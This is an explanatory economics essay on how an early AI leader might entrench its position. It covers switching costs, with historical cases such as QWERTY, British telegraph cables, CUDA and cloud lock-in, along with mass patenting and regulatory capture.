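The QWERTY keyboard is the standard example of an inferior product that became dominant. Paul David argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) that it won because it was already in use when touch typing spread in the late nineteenth century. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had it, and offices bought it because typists knew it. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, but hardly anyone switched, even though US Navy tests cited by David found that retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days.

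Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than the Dvorak layout. Its inventor, August Dvorak, was the Navy's expert on this kind of study during the Second World War, so he may well have influenced the Navy's tests of it. In a 1956 government trial, typists needed about 100 hours of practice on his layout to get back to their old speed. According to Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, Liebowitz and Margolis also cite estimates that the layout increases typing speed by 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. At 5%, a typist would have to type for 2,000 hours, about a working year, to make up for 100 hours of practice. Someone who types for an hour each working day would need about eight years.

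Laboratory evidence also counts against the idea that people get stuck with bad products. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no case of it in their 2009 experiments, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). But a few people in a laboratory can switch together much more easily than millions of typists and their employers. Kay defends David and Arthur, using probability theory to test reported myths about the origin of the keyboard layout.

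The critics are probably right that QWERTY does its users little harm. That matters less to a leading company than to an economist, because the company wants users to stay whether or not its product is the best. But lock-in helps a company only if it owns the product or standard that users are locked into. QWERTY has lasted about 150 years, but it did not give Remington, which sold the first QWERTY typewriters, lasting control of the market, because any manufacturer could use the same layout.

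### Britain's telegraph cables

British companies owned the undersea telegraph network that their customers relied on. From the 1850s they insulated the cables with gutta-percha, a latex from Southeast Asian trees that merchants shipped mainly through Singapore, a British port. One London firm made most of the world's long cables, and by 1896 British companies owned 24 of the 30 ships that could lay them. Rivals also needed permission to bring a cable ashore. Britain ruled many of the islands and ports along the main routes, and its companies had obtained exclusive landing rights in other countries, including Brazil.

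Larger telegraph companies attracted more business because merchants wanted to reach as many cities as possible. In 1892, British companies owned about two thirds of the world's cables. By 1911, they had so many spare routes that an enemy would have had to cut 49 cables to isolate Britain.

Foreign governments had less reason to accept this once Britain used its control against them. During the Boer War, Britain censored telegrams to southern Africa, including those of other countries, and France and Germany became keener to have their own cables. Germany bought its first transatlantic cable, which opened in 1900, from the London firm, but made the second itself four years later. By 1908, Britain's share of the world's cables had fallen to a little over half.

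On 5 August 1914, hours after Britain declared war, a British cable ship cut five German cables in the English Channel. Germany then had to use radio or other countries' lines. In January 1917 its foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a coded telegram offering Mexico an alliance against the United States. The telegram went over an American diplomatic line that passed through Britain, where British codebreakers read it. Its publication helped bring the United States into the war. Germany had owned cables but could not protect them, because Britain's navy controlled the water above them.

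The United States could challenge British cable companies in peacetime. In 1920 its navy stopped Western Union from landing a cable at Miami that would have connected with a British company's line to Brazil. The British company later gave up its exclusive rights.

Radio did more damage to Britain's cable companies. From 1926, shortwave stations linked Britain to Canada, Australia, South Africa and India at much lower cost than cables, and soon took about half of the telegraph traffic on those routes. Britain's main cable companies merged with Marconi's radio business in 1929. Polyethylene, a plastic, later replaced gutta-percha as cable insulation.

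Britain's lead in telegraph cables lasted about 60 years, long after other countries had learned to make them. The lead depended much more on ships, materials and landing places than on switching costs. Merchants could easily switch to radio for their next telegram because they had invested nothing in the cable company.

### Software written for one company's chips

Nvidia's customers have invested a great deal in CUDA, software it introduced in 2006 that lets programmers use its graphics chips for general calculation. Programmers have been writing and tuning code for CUDA ever since. They write for it because most AI developers have Nvidia chips, and developers buy Nvidia chips because the code already works on them. Unlike the QWERTY layout, CUDA belongs to a company, which makes it only for its own chips and uses its licence to restrict some ways of translating CUDA programs to run on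 others.

A platform's hold is weakest on its largest customers. Suppose moving to another company's chips costs $20 million in programmers' time and saves 10% on computing. A company that spends $50 million a year on computing saves $5 million a year and needs four years to recover the cost. One that spends $10 billion a year saves $1 billion and recovers the cost in about a week. Google trains its Gemini models on chips it designed, and Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia's.

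Shared tools make it easier for everyone else to switch chips. Researchers can describe a model in PyTorch, a free programming framework, without writing for a particular chip, though the fastest programs often still need code tuned by hand. Nvidia's best customers are building AI coding agents that should make this tuning easier, which could make those customers less dependent on Nvidia.

### Why customers rarely change cloud

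Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) that less than 1% of customers change cloud provider each year. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft each have 30–40% of the market for basic computing and storage in Britain and the European Economic Area combined, while Google has 5–10%. AWS and Microsoft have both earned well above their cost of capital for years. As an illustration, the CMA calculated that prices 5% too high would cost British customers about £500 million a year.

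A low switching rate does not prove that customers are stuck, since satisfied customers stay too. The CMA also found that each provider builds its services differently, so customers have to rewrite programs and retrain staff to move, and may have to pay to transfer their data. Microsoft charges AWS and Google more for some of its software than it charges some customers on its own cloud, which makes the rival clouds more expensive for businesses that depend on that software.

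Leaving is usually possible, however. *Nine-in-ten businesses can't ditch their cloud provider* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a survey in which most businesses said a move would take weeks or months. The headline exaggerates the problem, because even a few months is short compared with the decades a business may stay. The Dutch competition regulator, ACM, found that few energy suppliers there had changed provider, because they feared high costs and disruption, but that those that did were pleased with the result (statement carried by Analist.nl, October 2026). This suggests that some of the fear is excessive, though the companies that moved may have been the ones that found it easiest.

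For a foreign government, dependence on American clouds poses the same danger as dependence on British cables. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied suspending services to the court. That October the court was reportedly replacing Microsoft's office software with a German alternative, much as Germany had earlier built its own cables.

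### Changing one AI model for another

AI models are easier to replace than cloud services because their interfaces are similar. A business's program sends text to a model over the internet and receives text back, and many suppliers accept requests in the format that OpenAI made popular. To try a competitor's model, a programmer may need to change only the web address, the account key and the model name.

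Many businesses take advantage of this. In a 2025 survey of 100 technology chiefs by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, 37% used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found that same year that 11% of the teams it surveyed had changed supplier in the previous 12 months, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. The 11% is more than ten times the CMA's rate for clouds, though the two surveys measured slightly different things.

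Market shares can change even faster than these figures suggest, because a business that uses several models can give new work to the best one without dropping the others. Menlo Ventures estimated that OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50% in 2023 to 25% by mid-2025.

Replacing the model inside a complicated system takes more work. An AI agent that does a job in 20 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time will finish about 82% of jobs without a mistake. If a new model gets only 98% of steps right until programmers adapt their instructions to it, that share falls to 67%. Some technology chiefs in the Andreessen Horowitz survey said that building agents had made them more reluctant to change models. A business that has paid to train a closed model further on its own examples can take the examples to another provider, but usually not the trained model.

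Suppliers can also tie an AI model to a product that is harder to replace. Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, warn that cloud companies could do this through discounts or exclusive access to models. They welcome OpenAI's decision to offer its models on clouds other than Microsoft's. In 2025 the UK's competition regulator, the CMA, found that AI had little effect on which cloud customers chose, but expected it to matter more over time. The CMA now wants to check whether businesses that use Microsoft's software can freely choose AI tools other than Microsoft's Copilot, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*. Microsoft says that all its products are open and work with others.

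### What a personal agent knows about its user

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one person, such as by answering email or booking travel. After a year or two, it may have learned which colleagues expect a quick reply and which airline its user avoids. Even a more capable rival would have to learn all this from scratch.

Suppose someone's current agent saves them eight hours a month. A better one would save six hours a month at first and nine after a year of steady learning. A user who switched would save less time each month for the first eight months than if they had stayed. Because it would take a year and a half to make up the lost time, many people would not bother to switch.

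This hold does not depend on what other people use, so a rival can still win every newcomer. It would become a bigger obstacle to rivals once most people had an agent, because few newcomers would be left.

Users who switch agents can take some of what the old agent has learned with them. They can ask it to write this down and give the text to the new agent, and Anthropic lets users import memories from rival chatbots this way. A list of preferences is easy to copy, but what an agent has learned from thousands of small corrections is harder to transfer, especially if neither the user nor the agent can put it into words.

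The new agent also needs access to the user's accounts. Standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, give agents a common way to connect to other companies' services, but not permission to use them. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over an agent that shopped on Amazon's site for its users. A company that owns both a popular service and an agent could let its own agent in and keep others out.

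### Rules that make leaving easier

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to help customers leave. From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge for the move itself, including data transfer (Nordqvist, 2026, *EU cloud switching fees end in January*). They may still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early, and pass on the actual cost of transfers when a customer uses two clouds side by side. Customers must also pay their own engineers, and may have to pay both providers during the move.

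Hogg and Bulla expect a ban on cloud data transfer fees to change little. AWS, Microsoft and Google began waiving these fees for departing customers in 2024, and a report for the European Commission put the cost of a one-time transfer at less than 1% of yearly cloud spending. Hogg and Bulla think bundling and restrictive software licences matter more.

The CMA considered the fees a key barrier, particularly for small customers and those that store a lot of data. The 1% figure may well be too low for these customers. At Amazon's standard American list prices in 2025, storing a gigabyte cost about 2.3 cents a month and moving it out cost about 9 cents, so leaving would have cost a customer that used the cloud only for storage almost four months' bills.

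British regulators have so far relied on voluntary promises. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) reports that AWS and Microsoft agreed to give British customers at least 180 days of free transfers when they move, even if they move only one service. They also agreed to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's. The CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce the work of switching "at least to a degree". By October 2026 both companies had dropped the fees and started connecting their data centres, but the CMA still wanted them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds. It has not yet reported whether more customers are leaving. In November it was still asking developers how easily they could switch, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers' IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026).

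Phone companies offer better evidence of what such rules can do. In 2003, American mobile customers gained the right to keep their numbers when they switched carriers. The economist Minjung Park estimated that prices then fell by about 7% for the heaviest users and 5% for medium users, but only 1% for the lightest. The rule also helped customers who stayed, because carriers had to compete harder to keep them. But a phone number is much easier to transfer than a company's software, so the effect on cloud prices could be smaller.

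On 8 December 2026 the European Commission named AWS and Microsoft's Azure as the first cloud "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, giving them six months to comply. In *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, it said the two had led the market for nearly two decades and that their proprietary features made it hard to leave. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, but the Commission is still investigating how well the law suits cloud services (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*).

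None of these measures deals directly with what a personal agent has learned. In draft guidance, the Dutch regulator says the Data Act protects customers who use a service for its shared computing capacity, according to Rijo (2026) in *Cloud providers lose switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says*. Someone who uses an agent to run their diary might not qualify. European privacy law lets people move personal data they have provided from one company to another, but regulators have interpreted this to exclude conclusions that a company draws from the data. A user could therefore have the right to take two years of messages to a new agent but not what the old agent had worked out from them.

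## Can mass patenting block those who follow?

Mass patenting can raise followers' costs and keep them out of particular products, but it has rarely given one company control of a whole technology. Patents also depend on governments, which can override them. In his essay for Forethought, Davidson mentions patents among the resources a leader might seize. An AI system that invents quickly could let its owner apply for far more patents than human researchers could, and each patent could last much longer than current leads in AI.

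### What a patent gives its owner

A patent is a right to stop other people from making, using or selling an invention. Hall and Ziedonis (2001), in *The patent paradox revisited*, describe it as an exchange in which the inventor tells the public how the invention works and in return can exclude others for a fixed period. In the United States, that period now ends 20 years after the application. The invention must be new, useful and not obvious.

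A patent lets its owner exclude others from using an invention, but it doesn't give the owner the right to use it. Someone who patents a better brake for a patented bicycle still needs permission to make the bicycle, and the bicycle's inventor needs permission to fit the brake. A patent also applies only in the place that granted it. If a company has patents in the United States and Germany but not in India, anyone can make and sell the invention in India.

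### Fences, thickets and stockpiles

A company can fence off its product by patenting the substitutes for it. In the 1940s DuPont patented more than 200 alternatives to nylon. Fencing works best when there are few possible substitutes, because rivals can use any that the company hasn't patented.

A newcomer facing a patent thicket needs licenses to many patents at once. *Navigating the Patent Thicket* (Shapiro, 2001) traces the harm to a problem that the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot studied in 1838. Suppose royalties are the only cost of making a chip, and competition keeps the chip's price equal to that cost. Customers would buy 100,000 chips at a price of zero, and 1,000 fewer for each dollar added to the price. The table compares a single company that owns every necessary patent with several companies that each own one and set their royalties separately.

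| Patent owners | Royalty charged by each | Price of a chip | Chips sold | Total royalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $50 | 50,000 | $2.5 million |
| 4 | $20 | $80 | 20,000 | $1.6 million |
| 9 | $10 | $90 | 10,000 | $0.9 million |

Each owner sets its royalty without considering the sales the others lose as a result, so customers pay more and the owners together earn less than if they set royalties jointly. The owners can avoid this by cross-licensing, in which two companies let each other use their patents, or by forming a pool that licenses all the patents as a package. A thicket with many owners can therefore hold up the leader as well as its followers. It favours the leader if the leader owns most of the patents, or if the established companies license one another but charge newcomers heavily.

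Thickets are more dangerous when the patent office grants patents after production has begun. A manufacturer might have designed around a patent for $1 million before it built its factory. Afterward, a redesign might cost $200 million, and the patent's owner can demand almost that much. Shapiro calls this hold-up and considers it harder to solve than the problem of separate royalties, because a company cannot negotiate over a patent it does not know about.

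A company can also stockpile patents for bargaining. If a rival threatens to sue, the company can threaten to sue back, and the two will probably settle by cross-licensing.

### Why chip makers patented so much

Hall and Ziedonis studied this kind of stockpiling in 95 American semiconductor companies from 1979 to 1995. In surveys in 1983 and 1994, the industry's research managers ranked patents among the least effective ways to profit from an invention. They relied more on secrecy, being early, and skill in design and manufacturing. Yet between 1982 and 1992 the industry doubled its patents per million dollars of research spending, from about 0.3 to 0.6.

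Managers told Hall and Ziedonis that American courts had become friendlier to patent owners. In 1986 Polaroid won a case that forced Kodak out of instant cameras and led to damages of almost $1 billion. A chip maker with an expensive factory could not risk a similar order to stop production, so it wanted its own patents to trade. One manufacturer raised its yearly applications from around 100 in 1993 to more than 650 in 1996 on a fairly stable research budget, largely by patenting inventions it already had.

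The statistics support this explanation. Among 34 established companies, plant and equipment per worker made no clear difference to patenting in 1979–1983, but in 1989–1993 a company with 10% more plant and equipment per worker obtained about 6% more patents.

One executive estimated that a new manufacturer would have to spend $100–200 million on licences for basic methods and would get no technology that was still useful. A new factory cost more than $1 billion, so the licences added perhaps 10–20% to the cost of entry. That would deter a small company but not a rich one.

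Stronger patents also helped some newcomers. Companies that designed chips but paid others to make them used patents to attract investors and protect their products. Those founded after 1982 patented at almost five times the rate of other companies of similar size and research spending. Hall and Ziedonis had to leave out IBM, Motorola and the large Asian manufacturers, which owned many of the most important patents. Their results are therefore better evidence about companies that had to deal with a patent thicket than about those that owned the largest share of it.

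### Why a leader may invent less than its challengers

A leader has to make the next invention before it can patent it, and it may put less effort into research than its challengers. In Reinganum's model of uncertain research, the incumbent invests less than a challenger and gets the patent less than half the time.

Suppose a new product would earn $1 billion for whoever patents it, but would wipe out the $300 million that the incumbent's old product would otherwise earn. A research project to develop it costs $80 million and has a 10% chance of success. If nobody else is likely to succeed, the project is worth 10% of $1 billion, or $100 million, to a challenger. It is worth only 10% of $700 million, or $70 million, to the incumbent, which would lose the old product's earnings. So only the challenger goes ahead.

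If a rival were certain to make the invention soon, the incumbent would lose the earnings from its old product anyway, so it would have as much reason to invest as the challenger. The incumbent's reluctance to invest also matters less for small improvements that leave the old product on sale. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) cites Reinganum's finding that the incentive to pre-empt rivals is strongest for such improvements.

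An AI leader is probably less complacent than Reinganum's incumbent, because it can expect a close rival to overtake its product within months. Her result also depends on the two sides being about equally good at research, and an AI leader could have much more research capacity than its challengers. A large enough advantage might make followers give up, although according to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* they may stay in the race if they have some hope of moving ahead.

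### The Wright brothers and the aircraft pool

The Wright brothers made their first powered flight in 1903 and in 1906 received an American patent on their method of controlling an aeroplane. They sued a rival builder, Glenn Curtiss, in 1909 and won on appeal in 1914. The courts interpreted the patent broadly enough to cover Curtiss's hinged wing flaps, although the Wrights controlled their own machine by twisting its wings.

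Curtiss kept building aeroplanes during the dispute, and by 1917 his company was the largest American manufacturer. A German court rejected the Wrights' patent because Wilbur Wright and the engineer Octave Chanute had already described the method in lectures.

In 1917, after entering the First World War, the US government pressed aircraft manufacturers to pool their patents. Shapiro cites the resulting Manufacturers Aircraft Association as a good example of how owners can license patents that block one another. Members paid $200 for each aeroplane, of which $135 went to Wright-Martin, the successor to the Wrights' company, and $40 to Curtiss. An ordinary training aeroplane cost more than $5,000, so the fee added less than 4% to the cost.

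American manufacturers built 411 aeroplanes in 1916 and about 14,000 in 1918, but military orders explain most of the increase. Historians disagree about how much the patents had held the industry back. Ron Katznelson and John Howells argued in 2015 that the patents had not blocked manufacturers, and that the government wanted the patent pool so that it could pay less for the patents. On either account, the Wrights earned royalties from their patent but did not gain control of the industry.

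### German chemical patents after the war

German companies had a stronger hold on synthetic chemicals, receiving 70% of the American patents granted for synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910. During the First World War the United States confiscated German-owned patents, and from 1919 it licensed them to American companies. The Cato Institute's *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention* reports that 4,706 patents were confiscated and 1,246 of them were licensed.

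Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, used this episode to test whether the patents had held back American inventors. They examined 128,953 chemical patents from 1875 to 1939 in 7,248 narrow fields. American companies had received licences to German patents in 336 of these fields, so they compared changes in American patenting in those fields with changes in the rest. Tariffs and better scientific education affected all the fields, so they could not easily explain a difference between the two groups.

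American inventors obtained 0.151 more patents a year in fields with licences than in fields without them, an increase of nearly 25% on the average of 0.619. After further adjustments, Moser and Voena estimated an increase of about 20%. They found no such increase among French inventors, who could not use the licences. American companies chose which patents to license, so they may have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. But the estimates were only slightly smaller when Moser and Voena counted every patent that companies could have licensed.

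The full effect took eight or nine years to appear, because access to a patent did not give Americans the skill to use it. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia could not make a gout drug by following the confiscated German patent. The German company BASF had left essential details of the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser and explosives, out of its patent application, and American companies needed almost a decade to reproduce the process. The licences also helped the companies that used them most. At DuPont, the company's own licences had about four times the effect of licences held by other companies.

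### Opening Bell's patents

The Bell System, which ran most of America's telephones, lost control of its patents in peacetime. In 1949 the US government sued it for shutting rivals out of the market for telephone equipment. Under a 1956 settlement, Bell had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents for free. They made up 1.3% of all American patents then in force and included patents on the transistor.

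In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) matched Bell's patents with similar ones that other companies owned and counted how often later patents cited each group, as a measure of how much inventors built on them. Citations of the two groups had followed the same trend before 1956. In an earlier version of the paper (2017), they estimated that other companies' citations of Bell's patents rose by 17% in the first five years. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors, but only about 6% among large, old companies.

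According to the American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), the extra inventions were worth up to $5.8 billion, and the gap in citations closed in about 1961, roughly when the patents expired. The patents had therefore been an obstacle, mainly to small companies.

But the increase occurred only outside telecommunications. Bell's local telephone companies bought their equipment from Bell's own factory and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A rival could now use Bell's inventions for free but still had almost no customers. In telephone equipment, control of the network protected Bell more than its patents did.

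Bell's patents also show why the number of patents alone is poor evidence that a company tried to block rivals. An official inquiry in 1934 found that Bell owned or controlled 9,255 patents but used only 4,225 of the inventions. Some of the unused patents may have kept competitors out, but Watzinger and colleagues attribute many of them to Bell's unusually broad scientific research.

### Who invents when a machine does the work?

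An AI system cannot legally be an inventor in the United States. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents naming his AI system, DABUS, as the only inventor, but a federal appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that an inventor must be human. The European Patent Office and the highest courts to consider his applications in Britain and Australia also rejected them. South Africa granted Thaler a patent in 2021, but its patent office does not examine whether inventions qualify.

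A person can still patent an invention made with AI. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) compares AI to laboratory equipment. The human inventor must have "conceived" the invention, which means having a definite idea of the complete solution and not just a goal or research plan. A person who works out a particular battery with an AI system's help has probably conceived it, but asking the system for a better battery shows only a goal.

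The guidance does not settle whether a person can patent a finished design produced by AI just by reading it and understanding it completely. For new plants, it requires the inventor to have contributed to creating the plant as well as recognising that it was special. Courts might apply similar reasoning to other inventions.

Examiners will rarely raise the question, because the office presumes the people named on an application are the true inventors. Rich and Borella (2025), two patent practitioners, point out that the guidance replaced stricter 2024 instructions without a change in the law. They expect examiners to be more willing to grant patents. PYMNTS's *Patent Offices Race to Define Who Owns Agentic AI Inventions* (2026) reports that AI agents already contribute to patentable work on drugs, chips and materials.

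A leader could therefore obtain many doubtful patents but have trouble enforcing them. A rival with enough at stake could demand the records of how the leader made an invention. If a system had produced 10,000 designs overnight and one employee had signed for all of them, the records would weaken the leader's case. But a small follower might pay for a licence because it couldn't afford to challenge the patents.

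### Could a leader flood the patent office?

Writing the applications is no longer much of an obstacle. In Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*, current and former Google and Meta lawyers say that experienced attorneys often prefer AI-drafted applications in blind tests.

Official fees would not stop a rich company either. In 2025 the US patent office charged large companies about $2,000 to examine a basic application. At that rate, 100,000 applications would cost about $200 million, slightly more than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If the office granted them all, keeping the patents in force for their full term would cost about $1.6 billion more. Patents in other countries would add to the total.

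The patent office would struggle to examine so many applications. It receives roughly half a million new ones a year, and an examiner spends around 20 hours on each. Another 100,000 would take two million hours, a year's work for more than 1,000 examiners. The US Government Accountability Office has already warned that plans to reduce the office's existing backlog are unsustainable if examiners remain overstretched and keep leaving (Brachmann, *GAO Report*, 2026).

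A longer queue would delay the leader's patents too. American applications often take two years or more, by which time a follower may have moved to newer technology. But slow examination can make hold-up worse, because followers may build products before they know which patents will cover them. If examiners hurried, they would probably approve more patents that a court would later reject, and each challenge could cost a follower hundreds of thousands of dollars. The patent office could discourage mass filing by raising fees for companies that do it, or it could use AI to examine applications faster.

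### Publishing so that nobody can patent

Followers can counter mass patenting with defensive publication, which means describing an idea publicly to stop others from patenting it. This works because an invention is no longer new once someone has published it. IBM published this way for forty years in its *Technical Disclosure Bulletin*, which covered inventions it wanted to remain free to use but did not think worth patenting.

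AI makes this much cheaper. If a leader patents a new battery material, a follower's AI system could publish thousands of variations on it before the leader applies to patent them. The follower needs no human inventor and pays no examination fees. Publication cannot block an application the leader has already filed, but it can stop the leader from patenting further variations.

A publication counts as prior art only if the public can find it and a skilled person could make the invention from what it says. In 2016 the artist Alexander Reben used software to recombine the text of existing patents and published the results online as All Prior Art. Much of it made little sense. Today's AI models could write descriptions that a skilled person could follow. In 2024 the USPTO asked the public how examiners should treat machine-written publications.

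Defensive publication can prevent anyone from patenting an invention, including the company that publishes it. In the United States, an inventor has a year after publishing to apply for a patent, but in Europe publication usually rules out a patent immediately. Even accidental publication could do harm in medicine. A drug company may refuse to pay for clinical trials if an AI system has already published the molecule and competitors could copy it. Quinn (2026), in *The Patent Disclosure Trap*, warns that AI could weaken the economic foundation of drug discovery even as it helps researchers find new medicines.

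AI could also make inventions harder to patent by changing what counts as obvious. An invention cannot be patented if it would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. If such people routinely use AI, courts may decide that anything a common model can produce in a few minutes is too obvious to patent.

### Who holds AI patents now

Patenting in AI is growing quickly, but the companies with the most patents are mostly not those with the best models. *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (Esfandiari, 2026) reports the latest yearly count by IFI CLAIMS, a patent data company. In generative AI, the number of new patent families (groups of patents on the same invention in different countries) grew more in 2024 and 2025 combined than in the previous ten years, according to a World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) study described in *China Figures Prominently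 in WIPO Report Showing Generative AI Patent Activity Tripling* (Brachmann, 2026).

An earlier WIPO study counted about 54,000 generative AI patent families published between 2014 and 2023. More than 38,000 came from China and about 6,300 from the United States. The Chinese companies Tencent, Ping An and Baidu had the most, while Google's parent company, Alphabet, had 443. China's large lead in patents did not put it far ahead in AI. Many Chinese applicants file only in China, so their patents cannot stop anyone from using the inventions in the United States or Europe.

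Google has an American patent, granted in 2019, on the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. It has not publicly tried to use the patent to stop OpenAI, Anthropic or anyone else from building them. If Google sued, rivals could respond with their own patents, and courts might find Google's patent invalid or too narrow. OpenAI promised in 2024 to use its patents only defensively, with exceptions such as when another party threatens a claim or harms its users.

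No leading AI developer has announced using its models to patent in bulk, and the published totals do not show how many applications were written by AI or cover inventions made by AI. A recent campaign could also be hidden, because patent offices normally keep applications secret for 18 months.

### How governments can override a patent

A patent owner cannot stop the US government or its contractors from using an invention, and can only claim compensation. The government can also keep a patent secret, as it did with its wartime atomic inventions. A 2006 Supreme Court decision ended American courts' practice of banning infringing products almost automatically, so a private rival may also be able to pay damages and carry on.

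Other governments can issue compulsory licences, which let local companies use an invention without the owner's consent. Moser and Voena explain that the World Trade Organization's rules generally require an attempt to negotiate first, but not in an emergency. Brazil and Thailand have used such licences for HIV drugs. Merck called Brazil's decision an "expropriation of intellectual property" and warned that it would hurt patients who needed new treatments.

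These powers constrain firms more than states, but patents are also of limited use to a leading state. An American patent has no force in China, where Chinese courts decide what companies may do. American companies could use their patents to keep Chinese products out of the United States, and perhaps out of allied countries, but Chinese developers could continue to improve their technology at home. In a serious conflict, either country could confiscate the other's patents, as the United States did with German patents in 1918.

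### Secrecy, and the inventions worth patenting

A leader may gain more from keeping its methods secret than from patenting them. Followers could learn how a new training method works from the patent application, and the leader could not easily tell whether they were using it inside their own data centres. Secrecy also has no fixed end date and doesn't require a patent examiner's approval. But it gives no protection against a rival that discovers the same method independently, and staff can take the secret with them when they change jobs. A company can also combine the two approaches, as BASF did when it patented a product and kept part of the manufacturing process secret.

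Patents are more useful when buyers can take the product apart and there is no good way to design around the patent. Drugs often meet both conditions. A company with AI six months ahead of everyone else's could use that time to find the best molecules for several diseases and patent them. It might then keep rivals from selling them for ten years or more after clinical trials, long after its lead in AI had disappeared. The same could happen with an unusually good battery material or a magnet that needs no rare earths.

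Even then, the leader would control particular products rather than the ability to invent, and followers with equally good AI could look for alternatives. Faster research would shorten the useful life of patents on products that followers could replace, but it would make patents on the few irreplaceable products more valuable, because their 20-year terms would cover much more economic growth. But governments would have more reason to license those patents to others if whole industries or many patients depended on them.

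## How can an early leader shape regulation in its own favour?

A leading company can support rules that are more expensive for its followers than for itself, or it can try to keep regulation light. Expensive rules may preserve its lead for years. Light regulation saves it money but does less to keep followers out, because they benefit from it too. AI companies disagree about which to seek, and in the 2026 American elections they funded campaigns on both sides.

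### Why an industry might want to be regulated

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, although people tend to think governments impose it on companies to protect the public. A government can force people to do things, which no company can. Stigler thought an industry might use this power to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, weaken substitutes for its product or fix prices.

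He used American limits on oil imports to explain why an industry might prefer protection to cash. The limits cost the country at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. A cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the oil industry, but refiners would have had to share it with every newcomer it attracted. The $5 billion came to about $25 for each American, too little to make most people study oil policy, while the refiners had a great deal to gain from lobbying.

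Stigler expected that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry. The US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938. The number of licensed interstate trucking companies had fallen for decades, even though freight had grown enormously and more than 5,000 applications arrived each year.

An industry's largest company may gain less from regulation than its smaller rivals. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so officials tend to favour them. For example, the smallest oil refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, compared with 3.8% for the largest. Regulation can therefore protect existing companies from newcomers while weakening the leader's position among them.

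### What counts as proof

Scholars now call this "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler's article never used the phrase. Stigler believed that researchers could work out a law's true purpose by looking at who gained from it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject this method because nearly every regulation makes someone richer, so a researcher who looks for winners will almost always find some.

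Under a stricter test, anyone who alleges regulatory capture should define the public interest in a way that others could dispute, then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. They should also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to cause a good part of it.

Suppose a city requires every food stall to buy an expensive refrigerator, and a large chain gains when small stalls close. To prove regulatory capture, a critic would have to show that the rule served the public badly, perhaps because a cheaper refrigerator would have kept food just as safe. The critic would also need evidence that the chain knowingly pushed for the worse rule and that its lobbying influenced the city's decision.

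Carpenter and Moss show how easily scholars can substitute a striking quotation for evidence of regulatory capture. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, because it could be made "of great use to the railroads". His letter shows only what one interested observer expected, yet scholars have repeatedly cited it as proof that the railways captured the commission.

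They also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, the industry makes a regulation less useful, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off abolishing the regulation or replacing it entirely. They think weak capture is probably common.

### How rules can favour existing companies

A licence requirement keeps out firms that cannot get a licence, and even a rule that applies equally to everyone can be hardest on small firms. Suppose an AI safety law costs each developer $20 million a year. That would be 0.03% of revenue for Anthropic, which was taking in about $68 billion a year in late 2026, but 40% for a start-up with revenue of $50 million. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes economist Sam Peltzman's point that rules with real benefits can also have this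 effect. Drug approval is easier for large companies to afford, and American banking reforms in 2010 led many small banks to close.

Companies that have already paid to comply with a rule may want to keep it. The economist Kip Viscusi suggested in 1992 that this was why large textile companies had stopped asking for changes to a safety standard on cotton dust. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or public support could also explain the companies' silence.

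Exemptions for existing operators give them a clearer advantage. When a government tightens pollution limits for new power stations but not for old ones, the owner of an old station gains a cost advantage over newcomers. The same could happen in AI if a law banned training on certain data but let developers keep models they had already trained on it.

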